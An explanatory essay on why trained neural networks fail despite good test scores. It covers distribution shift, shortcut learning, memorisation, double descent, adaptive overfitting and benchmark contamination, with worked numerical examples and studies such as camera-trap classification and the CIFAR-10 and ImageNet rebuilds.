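# Why trained neural networks fail in unexpected ways, and how their faults are diagnosed

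## What counts as a pathological failure in a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by searching for values that give good answers on a collection of examples. Networks built this way now sort photographs, read medical scans and write text. People usually decide whether to rely on a network by measuring how often it is right on examples it was not trained on. Some networks score very well on this test and then fail in use, sometimes on inputs that a person would find easy. To tell these failures from ordinary mistakes, one has to know what training optimises and what the score measures.

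### Training as a search

*Machine learning in solar physics* (2023), a review article, describes a neural network as a very flexible function that uses internal parameters to turn an input x into an output y. For an animal classifier, x is the grid of pixel values in a photograph and y is a list of scores, one for each species. The parameters are the weights and some additive constants, which most people also call weights. With different weights, the network gives the same photograph different scores.

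The search needs a way to rank one setting of the weights above another. A loss function ℓ supplies it: a number that is small when the output is close to the correct answer and large when it is far off. Averaged over n training examples, the loss of a network f with weights w is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

*An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) uses the squared difference between output and target as the loss ℓ. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label.

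Gradient descent then does the searching. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases; the list of all these rates is the gradient, ∇L. Each step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, compares the weights to coordinates on a landscape and training to a long series of tiny steps downhill.

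The training loss L(w) depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. If two settings of the weights give the same outputs on those examples, they have the same loss, even if one makes the network respond to the cow in an image and the other to the field the cow stands in.

### What a test score guarantees

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will generalise, because a network with enough weights can reach it by storing the training examples. Generalisation means good performance on examples that played no part in training, so people divide the data before they begin. Gradient descent uses the training set, and a validation set guides the choices that gradient descent does not make, such as the learning rate or when to stop. The test set is held out until the end. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from a French computing laboratory,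 states that data that influenced the tuning no longer give a valid estimate of generalisation, even if no training step used them.

Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first train-test split to Woody Bledsoe, who worked with 1,800 handwritten characters that researchers at Bell Labs had collected from 50 writers in 1959. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, so his error rate of about 60% measured performance on the handwriting of new writers. If he had shuffled all the characters before splitting them, it would have measured performance on new characters from writers already in the training set, which is an easier problem.

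The guarantee behind a test score rests on the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"): each test example is an independent draw from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution, here, is the source of the examples with all its frequencies, so many cows, so many deer, so much fog. Write R for the network's true error rate over that source and R_S for its error rate on a test set of n examples. As Hardt and Recht explain, R_S is an unbiased estimate of R, and the likely gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The result behind this is Hoeffding's inequality:

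P(|R_S − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 test images, the measured error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability. With 100 images, the margin is about 13.6 points. This bound holds for any network, however large or opaque. That helps explain why benchmark testing has become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the dominant methodology for evaluating models. The bound assumes that the model was chosen independently of the test images, so it no longer applies if a team picks its model by test score.

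Even with a fresh test set, R is only an average. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object that the usual accuracy figure weights all examples and all mistakes equally. Calling a cat a dog counts as much as calling a person an animal, and a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

R is also an average over one distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* distinguish several forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input stays the same, as when snow covers the pasture. In label shift, how common each class is changes, as when a drought drives off the deer. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs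 and labels changes, as would happen if zoologists divided one species into two.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how much a classifier's error rose when it was tested at new locations. The images came from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at 20 places in the American Southwest. The researchers trained the classifier on images from ten of the places, using even days for training and odd days for testing. It was wrong on 19% of the test images from those ten places and on 41% of the images from nine places that had contributed no training data, although the species were the same and their overall frequencies similar. Both are correct test scores, but the 19% estimates the error at a known camera on another day, while the 41% estimates the error at a new camera. Even the 19% is slightly optimistic, because the researchers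 interleaved the days to avoid the seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife that a single cut-off date had introduced.

Much larger models have reduced this problem but not removed it. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, which can classify over 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps with no site-specific training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Across 20 traps for which the study gives separate figures, plain further training on labelled images from the site lowered average accuracy on the next period's images from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to scarce, imbalanced data and to changes in the data from one period to the next. A more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%.

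The i.i.d. test may not be the right ideal for models that generate text. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that people expect these models to handle wholly new inputs, and that an evaluation should therefore exclude any test example that closely resembles a training example.

### A high score and a wrong rule

Beery and colleagues also report that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" among its top labels but did not return "cow".

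A classifier like that could still pass its test. Suppose that 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass, and that 95% of the photographs of other animals do not. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time on the training set, and about as often on a held-out test set drawn from the same collection. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape is right only 93% of the time, because some animals are distant or half hidden. Anyone who chooses by test score will choose the grass rule, which will miss every cow on a beach. The grass rule is a shortcut, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same case to show how a classifier can solve its problem in an unintended way. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a classifier that depends on water to recognise ships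 may reject a ship in dry dock.

Real image classifiers use both objects and backgrounds as cues. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Noise or Signal*, using nine broad classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Networks trained on images with the object blanked out still reached roughly 40–50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%, so backgrounds carry a good deal of usable information. The researchers also trained networks on normal photographs and tested them on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. ResNet-50, a standard design, scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 75.6% when it came from a class picked at random. The 14-point difference between the two altered sets measures the effect of an uninformative or misleading background, which accuracy on the original pictures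 does not reveal. Clumsy editing does not explain the difference, because both sets involve cutting and pasting.

Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses context. They found that a network trained on randomised backgrounds was more robust to changes in background but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Using the background is therefore a good strategy for raising the test score. It is a mistake only if we require the label to depend on the animal, a requirement the test score does not check.

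Some failures in unusual settings are not caused by the setting alone. When Beery and colleagues cropped their images to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones. This narrowed the gap, but the rate at new places was still more than twice as high. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports something similar for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. These models do worse on photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds, and a gap remained after the researchers cropped the images and replaced the background with grey. Those photographs are presumably harder in some other way too, perhaps because of the animal's pose or size.

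Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have similar trouble. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions in which some cue points to the wrong answer, such as an open umbrella in sunshine when the question is about the weather. The best of fifteen models answered 37.9% correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored 64–85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are weak evidence by themselves, because Yang and colleagues built the set from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Models that played no part in the selection also dropped sharply (Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 51 points), which is better evidence, though a question that one strong model gets wrong is likely to be hard for others. Those models are no longer current, but researchers are still studying the problem. *Partition-Aware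 Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that such models may rely on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous.

### Errors, bugs and pathologies

An ordinary error is the kind already included in the test error. For example, a classifier might label a coyote as a bobcat because the image was taken at night and is blurred. Nobody can predict which images it will get wrong, but as long as conditions match those of the test, the share of wrong answers will stay close to the test error. The mistake comes from the blur, not from a wrong rule the network has learned, so a sharper camera might lower that share.

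A fault in the training code is a mistake in the program around the network. A script might pair each photograph with the label of the next one, or swap the red and blue channels when the network is used but not when it is trained. The code doesn't do what the programmer intended, so the fix is to correct it and train again. A good test score does not rule out such faults, since a script that copies test images into the training set will raise the score. The grass detector is different because correct code can produce it. Every line does what its author meant and gradient descent lowers the loss, but the classifier still fails on photographs taken on a beach.

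Whether that counts as a bug depends on the definition. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, 2019) defines a bug as "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification", meaning the system's intended functionality. This definition covers bad behaviour whether it comes from the code or the weights. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels a race car after a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, too little for a person to notice.

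The difficulty is in writing the specification. For a program that sorts a list, one line is enough, because the output must contain the same items in ascending order. Nobody can write the equivalent for "this picture contains a cow", which is why people train a network to do it. Anyone who could define a cow in terms of pixels could program the definition directly. The labelled examples take the place of a specification, but if they include no cows on beaches, they do not settle what the network should do with one. Kohli and colleagues accept that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. People can still often write a partial specification, a single property that any acceptable network must have, such as "a new background must not change the label". A tester can check this property without defining a cow, and checks of this kind are called stress tests.

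A pathological failure is a systematic failure that the usual test score does not reveal and that the intended solution of the task would not produce. A single misclassified photo of a blurred coyote does not qualify, because the error is not systematic. A weakness that visibly lowers the usual test score does not qualify either. Nor does missing a cow that is completely hidden behind a barn, because the intended solution would miss it too. A bug in the code can produce the same symptoms as a pathology, so it makes sense to rule one out first.

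The definition is imprecise where it refers to an intended solution, because people seldom write down their intentions and two users of the same network can want different things. A classifier that relies on grass to detect cattle may be good enough for a farmer who counts them in a single field, but not for an ecologist who moves cameras between habitats.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for how training produces such networks, and more than one may hold in a given case. The oldest is overfitting, where the network, or the people choosing among networks, fitted the particular examples rather than the pattern behind them. The second is that the network learned a shortcut, a rule like the grass detector that does well on the standard test and fails when conditions change. The third is underspecification, which means that one training procedure can produce many networks that score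 equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The fourth is that training rewarded a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and hard optimisation can raise the proxy without bringing the goal any closer.

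## Is overfitting to the training or test data to blame?

Overfitting can happen during training, when gradient descent fits the weights to quirks of the training set. It can also happen afterwards, when people compare many models on one test set and keep the one that scores best. A network that has overfitted its training data scores much lower on the test set than on the training set, which is easy to notice. Overfitting to the test data is harder to notice because it raises the test score.

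### What a network can memorise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much a network can store. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained on the result without changing any settings. Because the pictures no longer predicted the labels, a network could get the labels right only by storing them. A small version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, got all 50,000 right but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, but it scored 85.75% on the test set.

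The result also holds on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a bigger Inception network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes. On CIFAR-10, networks fitted the training labels even when random noise replaced the images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

This was a problem for the theory of the time. One standard way to guarantee generalisation is to show that a class of models is too limited to memorise. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best model in a class can match labels assigned by coin flips. If it is close to 0, training error is a good guide to true error. Zhang and colleagues argue that it must be close to 1, its maximum, for these networks, so it cannot guarantee that they generalise.

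Another standard explanation was regularisation, the name for any addition to training that discourages complicated fits. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. With both, Inception's test accuracy on true labels rose from 85.75% to 89.05%, so regularisation helped but left most of the performance unexplained. It did not reliably prevent memorisation either. The ImageNet network still learned about 90% of the random labels with its regularisers on, including dropout, which blanks out random parts of the network during training.

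Someone diagnosing a network can learn very little from perfect training accuracy, because a network can memorise wrong labels and learn a real pattern at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and their test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. Theorists have not settled why this happens. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same observation, that the learning algorithm has no simple model class and yet generalises well.

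### Why the worst size is in the middle

Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters, because a model with too few cannot express the pattern and one with too many fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained models of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training image, where the model could not classify new digits. Beyond the peak, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This shape is called double descent.

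A tiny linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights for a two-number input are (1, 0). The first training input is (1, 0), with label 1. The second is (1, 0.1), whose label should also be 1 but is recorded as 1.1 because of a measurement error. With two weights and two data points, only the weights (1, 1) fit both labels. Because the two inputs are nearly the same, the second weight must be large to account for the difference between their labels, so an error of 0.1 in a label becomes an error of 1 in a weight. For the new input (0, 1), the model predicts 1 instead of 0.

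Adding a third number that does not affect the answer changes the inputs to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1). Infinitely many sets of three weights now fit both labels. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about (1, 0.01, 0.10), and it gives 0.01 for the new input (0, 1, 0), which is nearly right. The larger model still fits the faulty label exactly, but can do so with small weights.

Gradient descent picks out this small solution without any instruction to do so. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains that when many solutions fit the data, gradient descent started from zero reaches the one with the smallest weights. He works out the consequences for a linear model with d weights β, n random training inputs with n smaller than d, and label noise of variance σ². The expected test error, beyond the noise that no model could avoid, is approximately

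(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n).

The first term comes from the part of the true rule that the data don't yet determine, and it shrinks as data are added. The second is the amplified noise, which grows without limit as n approaches d. In Nakkiran's example, d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and the true weights have length 1. The formula gives an error of 0.19 with 900 training points. Adding 90 more raises the error to 1.00, no better than a model that always predicts zero. Past the peak a different formula applies, and with 2,000 points the error falls to about 0.01.

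Belkin and colleagues saw similar curves in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which average the output of many decision trees. Such curves can also appear without noisy labels. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a toy network to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then rebuild the lists. When trained on few lists, the network gave each list its own direction in the two-number space, with the directions evenly spaced. When trained on many, it gave directions to five of the 10,000 features and largely ignored the rest. Test loss was highest at an intermediate number of lists, even though every training target was exact. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the network switched to general features once each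 feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. Henighan and colleagues expect their account to be too simple for real networks. If something like it holds, a real network might handle common features by a general rule and rare ones by memorizing examples.

Double descent is unlikely to explain a failure in a deployed model. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the effect is not expected under the regularisation that practitioners normally use, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It would also be easy to detect, because the peak appears in ordinary test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

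### When test loss rises and accuracy does not fall

The loss on held-out data often rises while accuracy on the same data holds steady or improves. Yet practitioners often use this loss to detect overfitting. When it starts to rise, they conclude that the network has begun to memorise, and they stop training.

Cross-entropy makes this possible, because the loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. If a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 held-out images and gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on each, the loss on each of the 20 is 4.6. If further training lowers that probability to one in a million, the loss on each rises to 13.8, which adds 0.18 to the average over all 1,000 images. Accuracy does not change, because the network was already wrong about these 20. If the loss on the other 980 meanwhile falls from 0.05 to 0.01,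 that lowers the average by only 0.04, so the average still rises even though the loss fell on 98% of the images.

In *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021) trained small networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, and recorded the loss on every held-out image throughout training. The loss fell for the great majority of images but rose to extreme values for a small minority. Images with extreme losses at the end had usually been outliers for most of training. Some weights grew at the same time, which Venter and colleagues take as a sign that the networks were enlarging them to fit unusual training examples.

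The experiments used as little regularisation as possible, so the effect is probably weaker in a network trained with the usual amount. Even so, average loss or accuracy can mislead on its own. The loss can rise without the network getting worse in general, and accuracy can stay steady while the network becomes more and more confidently wrong on a group of images.

### Does established theory already cover this?

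Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of these effects is peculiar to neural networks and that decades-old theory accounts for them. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, where a model can express anything but is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data using the low powers and generalises, but it can also use the high powers to fit pure noise exactly, as Inception fitted random labels. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that is not a neural network, to reproduce the experiment with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels.

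The theory he has in mind judges the model that training actually found. Rademacher complexity, by contrast, depends on everything the class of models could have fitted. Before seeing any data, assign each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R(h) is its true error rate and R̂(h) its error rate on n training examples. This resembles the Hoeffding margin for a test score, with an extra charge for having chosen h after looking at the data. The charge is small for models that had a large weight beforehand. If the weights favour models that compress well, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the size of the compressed model in bits.

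The random-label experiment is a good check on the bound. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits or so on average under any compression scheme. With n = 50,000, the margin is then above 1, or more than 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network that learned nothing. The bound can be informative only when the compressed size is much smaller, as it can be for a network trained on true labels. Even then, a margin of ten points would require compressing the model to about 1,400 bits. Researchers have found ways to do better, and Wilson cites a guarantee from this family that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%.

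Wilson argues persuasively that a network with the capacity to memorise its training data can still generalise well, but he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer more compressible solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that a complete theoretical account of double descent "remains elusive", although researchers have characterised it rigorously in linear and other tractable models. The two positions are compatible because a bound can certify a network after training even without a complete theory to predict what training will produce.

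The bound also has the main limitation of a test score, because R(h) is an error rate on data like the training data. A network that had learned the short rule "grass means cow" could compress well and so get a good guarantee, but still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### How reusing a test set inflates the score

The held-out test protects against memorised training data, but only if nobody has used its scores to choose the model. Popular benchmarks don't meet this condition because researchers compare their models on the same test images for years, publish the ones that do best, and build on each other's winners. Some of each winner's lead may be luck with those particular images, which is called adaptive overfitting.

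A simple case shows how much picking the model with the best test score can overstate its accuracy. Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 items. The standard error of each model's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, their scores roughly follow a bell curve centered on 90%, and the highest of the 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the center. The top model will therefore score about 91%, although its true accuracy is 90%, the same as the others.

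The inflation grows slowly with the number of models. A million independent models would raise it only to about 1.5 points. The size of the test set matters much more. With 100 items instead of 10,000, the best of the 1,000 models would score about 98%, an inflation of eight points.

Networks trained on the same data by similar methods tend to fail on the same images, so their errors are not independent. If the test set happens to contain a few extra hard images, all their scores drop, and no model gains an advantage. Picking the best model inflates the score only through luck that differs between models. If 90% of the variance in the scores is shared, the part that differs has a standard error of 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.09 points, and picking the best of 1,000 models inflates the score by about 0.3 points instead of one.

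Someone could inflate test scores more by using earlier scores to design the next model. On a test with two possible answers, a person could submit many lists of answers chosen by coin flip, keep the lists that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With enough submissions, the combined list would score far above 50% on the test but do no better than chance on new data. Nobody develops image classifiers this way, but researchers do learn from earlier scores. The arithmetic above doesn't settle how much this has inflated published scores, and measuring it requires new test data.

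### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a second test set of about 2,000 images, making it as close to the original as they could. The makers of CIFAR-10 had drawn their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and matched the proportions. This mattered because the classes have unexpected contents. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth_bomber". One author took the role of the students who had labelled the original data, and picked new pictures after looking at existing CIFAR-10 pictures for the same keyword. A second author reviewed the choices. The team removed near-duplicates of the original images and ran no classifier on the new set until it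 was finished.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. Like the original team, they collected pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed a given class. The new pictures came from a similar period to the originals.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

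| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues reject a decade of adaptive overfitting as the explanation for this result. If researchers had been tuning models to the test images, the later models would have had the most tuning, and their gains should shrink on new images. On CIFAR-10 the gains grew. The new accuracy was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a one-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either test.

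Chance does not explain the drops either, since the margin of error on each new test was about one point. Re-tuning the training settings on CIFAR-10 recovered only about 0.6 points. The remaining explanation is a difference between the old and new images, and Recht and colleagues showed that a small difference is enough. They knew what share of the workers had selected each candidate ImageNet picture as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, varying only how high that share had to be. This choice, which most people would regard as a detail of data cleaning, moved accuracy by about 14 points. In the main version, the average share was 73%, and accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In the second, the average share was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third, made of the pictures with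 the highest shares, the average was 93% and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the networks. The images were apparently not much harder for people. On the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the networks, human accuracy was about the same for old and new images. So there was a distribution shift between the old and new images, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid one.

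Recht and colleagues acknowledge one gap in this argument. The ranking and the slope would be the same if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score on it by about the same number of points. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs. During a competition, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers use the other part once, at the end, to decide the winners. If the split is random, the two parts differ only by chance, so any systematic drop in score from the first to the second must come from adaptation. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of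 substantial overfitting. Kaggle entrants have a strong incentive to raise the score they can see, so this is stronger evidence than the slopes.

Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why reusing the test set has caused so little overfitting. Researchers may in effect ignore tiny improvements, which limits how much the test set can influence their choices, or the models people train may be too similar for selection to exploit chance differences between them. The networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, which fits the second reason, but Recht and colleagues say their results hardly favour one over the other.

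### Leaked questions and chosen scores in language models

Language models can memorise the questions used to test them. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web, where benchmark questions often appear, sometimes with their answers. Questions a model has trained on are no longer held out. This problem, called contamination, can inflate a score even if nobody has used that score to select a model. It is a serious worry because Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels showed that a network can store answers that follow no pattern.

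An early measurement of overfitting to test data used GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set written by people to match GSM8K's style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship was only moderate. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Those models are now outdated, and GSM8K is no longer a useful test of leading systems, but writing new questions and comparing the scores still works as a way to detect overfitting.

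Selection matters more for language models when a developer can enter many versions and publish one. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranked models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions there and reveal only the best result. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. As with the 1,000 models, if all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings varied independently, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high. Rating the chosen version again on fresh votes would correct for this. The versions surely differed in quality, though, and choosing the best one is also ordinary product development, so its whole advantage can't be treated as inflation. The paper also reported that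 the large companies received far more of the arena's data than the makers of open models did, which let them train on the kind of question that visitors ask. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

A benchmark can also be faulty, which people easily confuse with overfitting. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. A model writes a fix for each bug, which is scored by running tests the model does not see. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI reported two separate problems with the benchmark. The training data of leading models had included some of the bugs and their solutions, which is contamination. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4% of them the tests rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer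 measured coding ability.

Leaked answers raise the score and faulty tests lower it, so the two can partly cancel and leave a total that looks reasonable. Both can also affect the same problem. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name, which the description of the fault never mentions. A capable programmer would fail with a correct solution, while a model that had memorised the original repair would pass. Neither more training nor keeping the problems secret will fix a faulty test. Someone has to read the failed answers and check whether they were really wrong.

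### How much of the failure is overfitting?

When a model fails despite a good test score, overfitting to the training data explains very little of the failure, because it would have lowered that score. Beery and colleagues' camera-trap classifier was not trained on any of its test images, so the 22-point rise in its error rate at new locations comes from the change of location.

Under the worked example's assumptions, adaptive overfitting could account for about one point of accuracy on a test of 10,000 images, and less if the models are similar. On the rebuilt tests, accuracy fell by around eight points for ordinary CIFAR-10 models and eleven or more for ImageNet models. The effect of adaptive overfitting also appears small in the Kaggle results, so most of those drops probably come from the slight change in the images. The effect can be larger on small test sets. A hospital that compares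 many models on 100 patients could easily overestimate the best model's accuracy by eight points.

The effect of contamination varies widely between models and tests. It raised GSM8K scores by up to 8 points for some models and by almost nothing for others, and it could account for nearly all of a model's score on a test whose answers the model has memorized. For a language model, it makes sense to rule out contamination with fresh questions before looking for a deeper cause. But contamination explains only why a published score was too high, not why a model whose score was accurate fails under a distribution shift.

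## Why do networks learn shortcuts that pass the test?

The camera-trap classifier had learned a rule that worked on new images from familiar cameras but often failed on images from other cameras. To explain this kind of failure, we need to know why training produces such a rule when a better one exists.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* groups decision rules by the tests they pass, using the toy task of telling stars from moons in small pictures. In the training pictures, every star sits at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. Most rules fail even on these pictures. Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel, for example, fails because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is overfitting. Rules based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the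 moons are smaller) pass both tests. A small network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

People would normally classify the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks this as the intended rule. An i.i.d. test can't distinguish the three rules either, because position also predicts the label in the test pictures. Information about which rule is intended has to come from elsewhere, such as a more varied set of pictures or the design of the network. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image.

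### When the background is the better cue

The grass rule had a higher test score than a rule based on shape alone. A network can also combine the two cues, but it may still follow the background. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows and half show other animals. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 90% of them, and the background does so in 95%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so a misleading shape in a cow photograph makes a misleading background no more or less likely.

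| Which cues are right | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| Background only | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| Shape only | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of the photographs, and the background is right in about two thirds of those (9.5 out of 14). The best predictor therefore always gives the answer that the background indicates, since the shape indicates the same answer in the remaining photographs, and it scores 95%. The shape affects only the predictor's confidence, which should be 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't.

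In a region where the background is right only half the time, this predictor's accuracy drops to 50%, while a rule based on shape alone would still score 90%. The link between background and label was a spurious correlation, which held in the training data but does not hold here. When the cues disagree in the new region, the predictor still gives its answer a probability of 68%, but the answer is right only 10% of the time.

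More data from the same source would not help, because following the background is the best strategy there. A different mix of data might help. If more than one photograph in nine came from places where the background is uninformative, and the network could not tell which places those were, the background's overall accuracy would fall below 90% and the best predictor would follow the shape. Sharper photographs would also work if they made shape right 96% of the time, because shape would then be more accurate than the background.

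Networks can also use texture as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. In ordinary photographs, skin and fur identify an animal well enough that a network can score highly while making little use of the animal's overall shape.

### When a simpler rule works just as well

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to test what happens when the intended rule scores as high as the shortcut, which the cow example doesn't explain. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands along the line, so a rule needed four thresholds. The researchers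 then rotated the data so that no single input to the network held one of these numbers by itself.

The best defence against small disturbances would be to use all 50 numbers, since an attacker would then have to alter many of them to change the answer. To see which ones the trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the numbers between examples. They then measured how well the networks still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling the first number lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling the other 49 together left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 numbers that had complex rules and one that had a simple rule. When the researchers removed the simple number, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex rules.

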